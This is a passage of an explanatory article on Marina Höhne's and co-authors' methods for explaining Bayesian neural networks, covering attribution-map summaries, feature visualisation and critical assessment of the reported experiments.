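# Marina Höhne's work on explaining Bayesian neural networks

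## What is a Bayesian neural network, and why is it hard to explain?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Drawing a value for every weight from that distribution gives one complete network, called a sampled network, and drawing again gives another. Researchers use BNNs mainly to judge how far to trust a prediction. If the sampled networks make different predictions for the same input, the BNN's prediction is uncertain.

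Marina Höhne heads the data science department at the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB) in Potsdam and is a professor at the University of Potsdam. She works on explainable AI, which covers methods for finding out what a network's decisions are based on. She and various co-authors have applied it to BNNs in two ways. One method maps which parts of an input influenced each sampled network's output, and the other generates images of what each sampled network responds to in a class such as "farm". Both can help show whether networks that give the same answer reach it in the same way.

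### One set of weights, or a distribution over them

An ordinary image classifier begins with random weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples, and the engineer keeps the final setting. The tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a point estimate, which keeps one value per weight and discards all other possible settings. Many of the discarded settings may fit the examples about as well but disagree on a new photograph, and a single trained network doesn't show this disagreement. Its class scores add up to one, but *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) warns against reading them as actual probabilities.

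The Bayesian approach starts from a prior, $p(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses which weights $\theta$ are plausible before training. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ then change it according to Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

The term $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$, the likelihood, measures how well a network with weights $\theta$ accounts for the labels in the training data. Weights that account for them well gain probability and the rest lose it. The result, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, is the posterior. To classify a new input $x^*$, a BNN averages the predictions of all possible networks and counts each in proportion to its posterior probability:

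$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

If three equally probable networks give "horse" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6. The spread shows uncertainty that could not be seen from the first network alone. Jospin and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from noise in the data.

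Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, because the integral in its denominator runs over every possible setting of the weights. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues, 2022) uses ResNet50, an image classifier with 25,557,032 trainable parameters. For that network, the integral has more than 25 million dimensions. A grid with just two trial values per weight would have more than 2 to the power of 25 million points. The formula doesn't simplify either, because the weights act through many non-linear layers. The integral for the prediction is hard to compute for the same reasons.

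Practitioners therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ from which they can draw samples. They draw $T$ networks and take the plain average of their predictions:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_t \sim q(\theta)$$

The quality of the substitute depends heavily on the shape of the true posterior, which can be pictured as a landscape where height stands for probability. A peak and its surroundings form a mode, in practice the neighbourhood of one trained solution. Training from a different random start usually ends on a different peak. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes the true posterior as "massively multimodal", though most of its modes are functionally equivalent. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections moves the weights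 to a distant point but doesn't change what the network computes. The posterior therefore contains fewer distinct ways to recognise a horse than it has modes. Even in very simple networks, though, the paper finds some modes that differ in function.

### Four ways to obtain sampled networks

Höhne and her co-authors work with four substitutes for the posterior. Two of them start from a single trained network.

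The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is wider in directions where moving the weights does less to worsen the fit to the data, so samples can spread further in those directions. A full description of that spread for ResNet50 would need a table with some 650 trillion entries, one for each pair of weights. KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) estimates it from far smaller matrices.

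Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units at each training step. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but MC dropout ("MC" for Monte Carlo, or random sampling) keeps it on, so each random pattern of switched-off units gives a new sampled network. The method needs no retraining and works on any network with at least one dropout layer, so it suits existing, non-Bayesian models. All the samples share one set of trained weights, and how much they differ depends on the dropout rate. Grinwald and colleagues try rates of 5%, 10% and 25%.

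The other two substitutes cover several trained solutions but require several training runs. The simplest is a deep ensemble, for which researchers train the same architecture many times from different random starts and treat each result as one sampled network. Bykov and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 networks. An ensemble can reach many modes, but it includes only one point from each.

MultiSWAG also covers the region around each point. Its building block, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), first trains a network as usual, then keeps training with a high or cyclical learning rate so that the weights move around near the solution. The mean and spread of the weights along that path define a bell-shaped distribution. MultiSWAG repeats this from different starting points and gives each resulting distribution equal weight. Grinwald and colleagues use ten such distributions.

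Methods that cover several modes do not necessarily give more variety than methods that cover only one. Two separately trained networks may compute nearly the same function, and a high dropout rate can disable so many units that the rest behave quite differently from the full network.

### The same answer for different reasons

Ten sampled networks might all classify a photograph of a horse as "horse" with a probability of about 0.95, even though six respond to the animal's head and legs and four respond to a photographer's watermark in one corner. This could happen if such watermarks appeared mostly on pictures of horses in the training data.

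This BNN is certain by the usual measure because its networks' outputs agree. But cropping out the corner with the watermark may change the answers of four of the ten networks. Uncertainty about the prediction is separate from disagreement about the reasons for it, and the averaged prediction captures only the uncertainty.

The six-to-four split is an invented example. When Bykov and colleagues examined a classifier trained on real horse photographs with watermarks, the watermark counted as highly relevant in at least 95% of the sampled networks. A flaw shared by nearly all the networks is a different problem from disagreement between them, and one cannot tell the two apart from the outputs.

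Standard explanation methods explain one network with fixed weights, so they can't be applied directly to a BNN, whose weights aren't fixed. A researcher could average the weights of the ten sampled networks and explain the result, but the averaged network may not resemble any of the ten. Averaging the ten networks' explanations instead would mark both the animal and the watermark as moderately important, as if every network had used a little of each. To see how the networks differ, a researcher has to explain each one separately and compare the results.

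### Two kinds of explanation

An attribution map, also called a local explanation, explains one prediction for one input. It is a heatmap that gives each pixel a positive score if it counted towards the chosen class and a negative score if it counted against it. There are many ways to compute these scores, and three of them matter for the work on BNNs.

The most basic method is the gradient, which measures how much the output for "horse" would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. It can miss important pixels because of saturation. When the output is already high, it may have levelled off, so a small change to an important pixel has almost no effect and the gradient there is close to zero.

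Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a reference image $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any feature, such as a black picture. It moves in a straight line from there to the real image $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way. For pixel $i$ and network output $f$, the score is:

$$R_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

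Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Höhne and her co-authors use most, works backwards through the network. It begins with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it arrives at the pixels. In the basic version, unit $i$ receives from unit $j$ above it a share in proportion to its contribution $z_{ij}$, which is its activation multiplied by the connecting weight:

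$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If a unit with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from the two units below, those units get relevances of 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Since the formula includes the weights, ten sampled networks produce ten different maps of the same photograph.

Feature visualisation needs no photograph at all. It asks for the input that would excite a chosen part of the network most, for instance the output for "horse", and constructs it. A program starts with an arbitrary image $v$ and changes its pixels step by step so as to increase the activation $a(v)$, together with a term $R(v)$ that favours natural-looking pictures:

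$$\hat{v} = \underset{v}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\, a(v) + R(v)$$

Without the second term, the result tends to be fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but means nothing to a person. With it, the picture may contain recognisable parts, such as manes and legs, or, less fortunately, something like lettering. This global explanation shows what a network responds to in general, but not whether any of those features played a part in a particular decision. An attribution map can mark the corner of one photograph, but it takes many photographs to establish that the network relies on watermarks.

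### Höhne's part, and why explanations need uncertainty

Höhne studied technomathematics, worked on controlling prosthetic limbs at the company Ottobock, and received her doctorate from the Technical University of Berlin in 2017, according to ATB's *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy* (2022). In 2020 she founded the Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab at the university with funding from the German research ministry. She moved to Potsdam in November 2022, and the group was to follow her.

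*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020), the first paper in the series, motivates the work by arguing that people who take a heatmap at face value may trust it more than it deserves. In its example, a standard network classified a photograph as "castle", and LRP marked both the castle and a nearby gas lamppost as relevant. A reader can't tell from a single map whether the lamppost should be marked. When networks were sampled by MC dropout and a map was made for each, the castle's score stayed positive almost throughout, while the lamppost's ranged from positive to negative.

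Pathology is their main practical case. A scan of a tissue section is so large that software cuts it into small patches, and a network then labels each patch as cancer or not. A BNN adds an estimate of how certain each label is. An explained BNN would also separate the tissue that nearly all sampled networks treat as evidence of cancer from the tissue that only a few do. Höhne describes uses for both high-certainty and high-uncertainty explanations in *Intelligent machines also need control*, a profile by the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). She says that explanations with high certainty could speed up diagnosis by pointing to the regions most likely to be cancerous, while those with high uncertainty could be used in screening to "reduce the risk of overlooking important information". These hopes are sensible but unproven, and Bykov and colleagues list the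 lack of a full evaluation with human users among the limitations of their work.

The papers appeared over five years. *How Much Can I Trust You?*, a June 2020 preprint with Höhne as one of five authors, combined sampled networks with LRP. In August 2021, Kirill Bykov, Höhne and colleagues released the first version of *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, which introduced the summary maps called Union, Intersection and UAI+. Bykov and Höhne contributed equally to it, and she was one of three corresponding authors. The preprint on feature visualisation, with a learned measure of how much two visualisations differ, followed in January 2022. Dennis Grinwald is its first author and Höhne its last, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published this study in November 2023 and a revised *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* in September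 2025, with more cautious claims about what the differences between maps reveal.

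## How can one prediction be explained when many networks make it?

Bykov and colleagues explain a BNN's prediction by drawing about 100 networks from an approximate posterior and computing an attribution map for each with an ordinary method such as LRP. They then average the maps, take percentiles at each pixel, or cluster whole maps.

Each set of weights $\theta$ gives exactly one map $R_\theta(x)$ of an input $x$, so a distribution over weights is also a distribution over maps. This is the explanation distribution. Sampling from it takes two steps:

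$$\theta_t \sim q(\theta), \qquad R_t = R_{\theta_t}(x), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

The procedure works with any attribution method and any substitute for the posterior. It computes one map per network, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* already contained much of this under the name B-LRP (Bayesian LRP). It sampled 100 networks by MC dropout and displayed the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the LRP maps. The later paper extends the idea to other attribution methods and posterior approximations. It also adds a theorem about the average map, a new summary called UAI+, the clusters, and tests on images where the object's position is known.

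### Summarising the maps pixel by pixel

Suppose five sampled networks all classify a photograph as "cat", and their attribution maps give three pixels the scores below. With so few networks, the lowest and highest scores can stand in for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Pixel | Scores in the five networks | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Share above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 100% |
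| B | 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| C | 0.4, −0.4, 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

Pixel C counts for the class in two networks and against it in two others, but its mean is the same as that of a pixel that no network responds to.

The Intersection map uses the 5th percentile, so if a pixel is positive there, at least 95% of the sampled networks give it positive relevance. In the example, only pixel A meets this condition. The Union map uses the 95th percentile, so a pixel can stand out even if few networks rely on it. Pixel B looks as important as pixel A in the "highest" column, but its 0.9 comes from one network. With 100 networks, about five would have to give a pixel high relevance before the Union map showed it. Bykov and colleagues illustrate the two maps with a photograph of a cat. The Intersection map highlights only the eyes and nose, while the Union map covers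 almost the whole animal, including whiskers that the standard LRP map leaves out.

UAI+ counts how many networks give a pixel clearly positive relevance. The authors first divide all positive scores by the largest score in any of the maps, so that one threshold, $\epsilon = 0.05$, suits every attribution method. With $\tilde{R}_{t,i}$ for the rescaled score of pixel $i$ in network $t$, the summary is:

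$$\text{UAI}^+_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde{R}_{t,i} > \epsilon\right]$$

The paper's definition reverses the inequality, describing UAI+ as the probability that relevance is *less* than the threshold. Under that definition, pixel A would get 0% and rank as the least important of the three. The paper's figures colour high values red and label them as important, which makes sense only if UAI+ is the share above the threshold.

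Pixels B and C have the same UAI+ value, although pixel C is evidence against the class in two networks and pixel B in none. The Intersection map distinguishes them. However, percentiles are calculated separately for each pixel, so the resulting map may not match that of any single network. In the example, the lowest scores are 0.7, 0 and −0.5, but no network gives all three. A percentile map therefore can't show which pixels the networks use together.

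### Sorting whole maps into clusters

Clustering leaves each map intact. Bykov and colleagues use SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to compare many networks' maps of one image. Other researchers had developed the method to compare one network's maps of many images.

The authors first bring the maps to a common scale, shrink them by averaging neighbouring pixels, and link each map to the ones most similar to it. If the linked maps formed three completely separate groups, a matrix computed from the links, called the Laplacian, would have three eigenvalues of zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the authors instead count the eigenvalues close to zero that come before a sudden jump, and use that count as the number of clusters. A standard algorithm, k-means, then assigns each map to a cluster. The average map of a cluster shows what its members have in common, and the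 cluster's share of all the maps indicates how common that pattern is.

This procedure gave seven clusters for one picture of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. The maps came from a small network with a dropout rate of 50%. According to Bykov and colleagues' 2021 figure caption, they showed absolute gradients, which do not indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class. This single example illustrates the procedure but does not test it, and the revised paper no longer includes the assumption that each cluster corresponds to a mode of the posterior.

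### What the average map explains

Since a BNN's prediction is an average over networks, a user may want a map of that average. Computing it directly would mean keeping all 100 networks and their intermediate results in memory at once. Bykov and colleagues prove that, for some attribution methods, the average of the separate maps is the same thing:

$$\mathcal{T}_x\left[\mathbb{E}_\theta[f_\theta]\right](x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathcal{T}_x[f_\theta](x)\right]$$

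Here $f_\theta$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{T}_x$ is the attribution method, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over the posterior. The left side is the explanation of the average output, and the right side is the average of the explanations.

The two sides are equal if $\mathcal{T}_x$ is linear and works the same way for every network. Linear means that the map of a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their maps. Taking a gradient is linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For example, if brightening a pixel by one unit raises the output by 3 in one network and by 1 in another, it raises their average output by 2. Integrated Gradients is also linear because it only sums and rescales gradients.

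The theorem also covers LRP-0, the basic rule given earlier, in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. In these networks, LRP-0 amounts to multiplying each pixel by its gradient. The result holds only "almost everywhere" because a ReLU unit has no derivative at zero, but this affects a negligible share of possible inputs.

Most of the paper's experiments use methods outside the theorem. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator of the basic rule, LRP-0, to keep it away from zero. *How Much Can I Trust You?* sets that number to $10^{-9}$, so the difference from LRP-0 should rarely matter. LRP-CMP differs more because it combines different rules for different layers, including one that favours positive contributions. The equality does not hold for absolute gradients. If a pixel has a gradient of +2 in one network and −2 in another, the gradient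 of the average output is zero, but the average of the absolute gradients is 2.

The average output can also differ from the BNN's prediction. The theorem concerns raw outputs, before the network converts them into class probabilities, whereas the BNN's prediction averages the probabilities. The two averages can favour different classes. Suppose three networks classify inputs as "horse" or "not horse", and they give "horse" raw scores of 5, −2 and −2 for one input. The average score is 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58. But the separate probabilities of 0.99, 0.12 and 0.12 average 0.41. The average map would then explain a score that favours "horse", although the BNN predicts "not horse". A researcher using gradients or Integrated Gradients can avoid this by explaining the class probability instead of the raw score.

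Sampling only some of the possible networks adds a further error. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit for it in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. For a 32-by-32-pixel map with scores between 0 and 1, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every pixel's average over 100 networks is within about 0.23 of its average over all possible networks. Typical errors should be much smaller than this worst case. The guarantee doesn't cover percentiles or any error from replacing the true posterior with an approximation.

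Averaging can also be used just to clean up a noisy map. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) multiplied the weights of one trained network by random numbers centred on 1 and averaged the maps of the altered copies. They chose the amount of noise that reduced the network's accuracy above chance by about 5%, and found that ten copies were enough. On images of digits, the localisation score for gradient maps rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

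NoiseGrad differs from the 2025 paper's method in that it keeps only the average of the maps and discards how the maps differ. This is a clearer distinction than the one the 2025 paper draws, which is that NoiseGrad adds noise instead of sampling from a posterior. *NoiseGrad* presents the noise as a crude approximation to a "tempered" posterior, one flattened so that samples spread more widely, and MC dropout also amounts to multiplying the weights by random values.

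### The test on digits

Bykov and colleagues tested whether maps point to the right part of an image by using handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, so that the right part was known. Each digit occupies 16 by 16 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, and the background is unrelated to the label, so relying on it doesn't help a network classify the digit. For each of 10,000 test images, they computed 100 LRP-ε maps with a deep ensemble, 100 with a Laplace approximation and 100 with MC dropout. Their baseline is the map of a single network with the average weights. The ensemble has no baseline because it has no such network.

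They scored the maps in two ways. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random pixel on the object has a higher score than a random pixel elsewhere. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. Relevance mass is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the object:

$$\text{MA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} \max(R_i, 0)}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} \max(R_i, 0)}$$

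| Map | Ensemble: AUC / mass | Laplace: AUC / mass | Dropout: AUC / mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.25 |
| Baseline | none | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.94 |

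The random map's relevance mass is 0.25, which is exactly the share of the image that a 16-by-16 square covers. The "object" was therefore probably the whole square around the digit, as in NoiseGrad, not just the digit's strokes.

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Union map is better at showing everything the BNN has learned about the object, while the Intersection map shows less but is more reliable where it is positive. Averaging is hardly better than the single baseline map on either measure.

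The AUC figures have another possible explanation, which the authors don't discuss. Background pixels might score close to zero in every network, while pixels on the digit range evenly from −1 to 1 across the networks, so that none of them favours the class on average. The average map would then be close to zero everywhere, with an AUC of about 0.5. At the 95th percentile, every digit pixel would score about 0.9, giving an AUC of 1. At the 5th percentile, they would all score about −0.9, below the background, giving an AUC of 0.

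The measured values are less extreme but follow the same pattern. They are also nearly symmetrical around 0.5, with the Union and Intersection AUCs adding up to between 1.01 and 1.03 in all three settings. Wide variation on the digit could therefore produce the whole AUC pattern, even if the Union map showed no additional evidence for the class. The paper doesn't include a map of each pixel's standard deviation, which would help to check this. If variation is the cause, that map should score about as well as the Union map.

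Variation alone can't explain the ensemble's relevance mass. In the imagined case, no pixel is positive at the 5th percentile, so the Intersection map would have no positive relevance to measure. The actual score of 1.00 indicates that some pixels are positive in nearly all the networks and that these pixels lie on the digit. It doesn't indicate how many, since a map with one positive pixel on the digit would also score 1.00.

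The Laplace results contradict the paper's general claim that the Intersection map has the best relevance mass. The map scores 0.78, below the baseline's 0.85. Its standard deviation across images is 0.41, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, so nearly every image must have scored close to either 0 or 1, with roughly a fifth near 0. Perhaps no pixel in those low-scoring images was positive in 95% of the networks, and the software recorded the empty map as zero. The positive pixels could also have been in the wrong place.

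### Cancer cells and watermarks

The medical test used 22,302 patches of lung tissue from 200 cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A network with dropout learned to separate cancer from other tissue with 87% accuracy. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the patches, and Bykov and colleagues measured how well each map ranked those cells above the rest of the tissue.

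The baseline map had an AUC of 0.653 and the average map 0.664. The score rose steadily with the percentile, from 0.596 at the 1st to 0.682 at the 50th and 0.720 at the 99th. Even the lowest percentile did better than chance, unlike in the digit test, so variation around zero can't be the whole explanation here.

The gain of 0.067 over the baseline is modest, and scores varied widely between images (standard deviation about 0.17). The paper doesn't give the number of annotated images or an image-by-image comparison, so it is unclear whether the Union map helps a little on most images or a lot on a few. The best result also depends on the 99th percentile. If the authors used their default of 100 networks, one or two maps determine each pixel's value at that percentile, and *How Much Can I Trust You?* had cautioned that percentiles as extreme as the 1st need more samples.

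Since no pathologists used the maps, the test can't show whether the maps speed up diagnosis. It supports only the narrower claim that high percentiles locate marked cells somewhat better.

The watermark test checks for the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. A network shows this effect when it reaches a correct answer through an irrelevant clue, such as the watermark on the horse photographs. The Intersection maps highlighted that watermark, as well as Chinese-language watermarks that earlier work had linked to the ImageNet classes "carton" and "monitor". The 2021 version also reported high UAI+ values on the rider in one horse photograph.

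This is the Intersection map's most convincing use, because a mark that appears in 95% of the maps is unlikely to be an accident of any one of them. However, the evidence is a few example images, and the authors don't report how the predictions change without the watermarks.

The horse photographs also show a weakness of localisation measures, which assume that the network relies on the object. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, an accurate map puts relevance on the watermark and scores poorly, while a misleading map that highlights the horse scores well. The design of the digit images avoids this problem, but the tissue images are still open to it because a network might recognise cancer partly from the tissue around the marked cells.

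A fidelity measure tests a map by altering the pixels it ranks highest and recording how quickly the network's output for the class falls, so the object's location isn't needed. Bykov and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2020 on 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet photographs. The 5th-percentile maps identified the most relevant pixels better than standard LRP, particularly among the first 12% of pixels altered. The high percentiles score better on localisation AUC, so the choice of measure affects which summary looks best. In 2025, Bykov and colleagues decided against fidelity measures because they assume one explanation per prediction, and no standard version exists for a distribution of explanations. But a percentile map is a single ranking of pixels, so it can be tested this way. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality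 Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, have since used both kinds of measure to evaluate percentile maps of electrical signals.

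## What does each sampled network look for?

Grinwald and colleagues use feature visualisation to find out what each sampled network responds to across a whole class. For each network $t$, they search for an image $v_t$ that strongly raises the network's raw score for a chosen class, such as "farm". They keep the class and search settings the same, so the images should differ mainly because the networks' weights differ.

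The farm images usually mix several things, such as red barns, tractors, animals, crop fields and pasture fences. The authors identified these objects by eye because the method doesn't name them, and the images are often ambiguous enough that another viewer could see something else.

The results depend on the search's step size. With a step size of 0.005, the search had still not settled after 512 rounds, while a step size of 0.5 gave images with exaggerated contrast. Starting from a different image moved the objects and slightly changed their shapes, but the same kinds of object appeared.

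### The sheep in the farm photograph

The authors first tested whether such images carry any information about a network's decisions. They trained ResNet50 on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and sampled ten networks using MC dropout at a rate of 5%. They then picked a farm photograph on which the networks disagreed. Four classified it correctly, and the other six classified it as "barn" or "vegetable garden".

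Most of the six wrong networks had farm images with fur or with shapes like sheep, horses and cows, while the images of the four correct networks had none. The photograph showed no animals, and the authors suspected that this was why the six had misclassified it. They cut a small sheep out of another farm photograph, which all six had classified correctly, and pasted it into the first. All ten networks then classified the edited photograph as "farm".

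They report two similar cases. In one, the networks that were wrong had animals in their images, and pasting in a horse corrected them. In the other, they had red barns in their images, and pasting in a red barn corrected them. The second result is more surprising because Places365 also has a "barn" class, and the edit could easily have pushed the networks towards that class instead.

Editing the photograph gives better evidence than looking at the images alone, because it tests how changing the input affects the output. The sheep, or something about the pasted patch, counted as evidence for "farm" in the six networks. This doesn't show that those six rely on animals more than the other four do, because the four already answered "farm" and had no wrong answer to correct. If the sheep raised the "farm" score by the same amount in all ten networks, the six that had fallen just short would change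 their answers and the four would not, as observed. The change in each network's score would show whether the six rely on animals more, but the authors report only the final labels.

They also report no control patch. Adding a rock or a dog of the same size would show whether the particular object mattered or any new object would have the same effect. A stricter test would swap the objects, adding a barn for the networks with animals in their images and a sheep for those with barns. If the images reveal different strategies, the swapped objects should help less. Without such tests, the three hand-picked cases illustrate the idea well but only weakly confirm it.

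### Putting a number on the differences

A person can compare ten images by eye but not a thousand, and comparing them pixel by pixel gives misleading results. Measured this way, a picture of a barn can be closer to a blank picture than to one with the same barn shifted slightly. For example, a strip of four pixels with one bright spot can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0). Moving the spot one place to the right gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which is at a squared distance of 2 from the original, while a blank strip is at a squared distance of only 1.

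Grinwald and colleagues therefore train a second network, $g$, to turn each image into a short list of numbers, so that distances between the lists reflect content better. It consists of a ResNet18 image network with two further layers on top, and it learns by a contrastive method called SimCLR. The training program makes two altered copies of each feature visualisation by cropping, recolouring or mirroring it at random. It then adjusts $g$ to bring the two copies of one image together and to move copies of different images apart. For a copy $i$ whose partner is $j$, SimCLR's standard loss is:

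$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The $z$'s are the outputs of $g$, $s$ measures how similar two of them are, and the authors set the constant $\tau$ to 0.5. The loss is small when a copy is much more similar to its partner than to anything else in the batch. Cropping and mirroring move a barn without removing it, so $g$ learns to ignore the barn's position.

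The training uses no labels, so $g$ gets no information about which images show barns. Training even pushes apart two barn images that come from different networks. They stay close only because their altered copies are hard to tell apart, which could also be true of two images that share a texture but no object.

The diversity of a set of $T$ networks is the variance of the mapped images:

$$\text{FVVar} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert g(v_t) - \bar{g} \right\rVert^2, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(v_t)$$

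It is zero if all the images land on the same point and grows as they spread out.

To check the measure, the authors generated five images from different starting points for each of 100 networks. Images from the same network were much closer together than images from different networks, and the two sets of distances were clearly separate. The starting point therefore adds little to the measured diversity. This is partly by design, because a new starting point mostly moves objects around, and $g$ was trained to ignore such moves.

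### Does diversity go with uncertainty?

The second check compares diversity with predictive entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain a BNN's averaged prediction is:

$$H(x^*) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(y^* = c \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) \log p(y^* = c \mid x^*, \mathcal{D})$$

The entropy is zero when one of the $C$ classes has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Across 100 sets of 100 networks each, the diversity of a set's images correlated with its average entropy on the data, with a coefficient of 0.83. Grinwald and colleagues take this as a sign that their distance reflects real differences between networks.

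However, entropy measures more than disagreement. In the earlier example, three networks gave "horse" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, with an average of 0.6. The entropy of that average is 0.67, using natural logarithms. Three networks that all gave 0.6 would have the same entropy without disagreeing. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) describes the usual way to separate the two cases. Predictive entropy is the sum of the networks' average entropy and their mutual information, which measures how much they disagree. The sum is 0.38 + 0.29 for the first three networks and 0.67 + 0 for the others. Höhne and her coauthors correlate diversity with the total, so their result doesn't show which part is responsible.

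This matters more because of how the sets were built. Each set began with a random network from a large pool. The program then repeatedly took from the pool the network whose image was closest to that of the last one added. Chosen networks were not returned to the pool, so early sets could come from dense groups of similar images, while later sets had to use what was left. The most diverse sets may therefore consist largely of networks with unusual images. If such networks also individually tend to make uncertain predictions, diversity and entropy would rise together even if differences in strategy had no effect on uncertainty. Splitting the entropy into its two parts would help rule this out.

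### Which approximation gives the most varied images?

The authors next compared different approximations of the posterior for the class "farm", using 100 networks from each. In the table, 1 stands for the least varied images and 5 for the most varied.

| Approximation | Rank by diversity | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| KFAC | 1 | 54.78% |
| MultiSWAG | 2 | 56.64% |
| MC dropout, 5% | 3 | 55.68% |
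| MC dropout, 10% | 4 | 55.07% |
| MC dropout, 25% | 5 | 51.69% |

Dropout gives more varied images than MultiSWAG at every rate tested, even though MultiSWAG trains ten networks separately and all the dropout samples share one set of trained weights. Dropout at 25% is the most diverse approximation and also the least accurate. Its images are visibly poorer in quality, and several groups differ in colour scheme, including two in yellow, two in grey and one in blue. Some of this diversity probably comes from dropout damaging the network. But damage is a poor explanation for the whole ranking, because dropout at 5% gives more varied images than KFAC and is also slightly more accurate.

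To see what the differences were, Höhne and her colleagues sorted the mapped images into clusters with k-means. KFAC gave two clusters of equal size. Nearly all of its images contained most of the farm objects, but tractors were more prominent in one cluster and red barns in the other. The clusters for 5% dropout were more specialised. One showed mainly red barns and crop fields, another tractors and crop fields, and a third animals and fences.

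MultiSWAG gave about ten clusters, and most of the networks drawn around the same trained solution fell into the same cluster. The clustering had no information about which solution a network came from, so this is good evidence that the distance measures a real difference between networks. But only three clusters favoured particular objects. The other seven contained a similar mix of everything, so separate training runs produced detectable differences in the images, but usually not a preference that a person could name.

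The authors chose the number of clusters by hand, based on two-dimensional plots of the mapped images and whether recognisable objects ended up together. This makes tidy, nameable clusters more likely, so the counts are not independent evidence that a BNN has that many strategies.

The diversity ranking has a different weakness. The authors trained a separate map $g$ for each approximation, using only that approximation's images. Training pushes $g$ to move different images apart, so a map trained on nearly identical images has to enlarge the small differences between them. A distance of 1 may therefore mean different things for KFAC and for dropout. The ranking agrees with the authors' visual inspection, but a single map trained on all the images would make the comparison much more reliable.

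Whitaker and Whitley (2023) made similar comparisons outside BNNs in *Interpretable Diversity Analysis*, using several interpretability methods on "child" networks that start from the same trained parent. Like Grinwald and colleagues, they argue that differences between outputs give little insight into how networks represent what they have learned.

### What happens as networks get wider

The last main experiment varied the width of a network, meaning the number of units in each layer. The authors trained an image classifier called WideResNet28 at five widths, from 0.2 to 10 times the standard one, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At each width, MultiSWAG produced ten modes. The authors drew 100 networks from each mode and generated an image of "castle" for all 1,000. They then separated the differences between modes from those within a mode:

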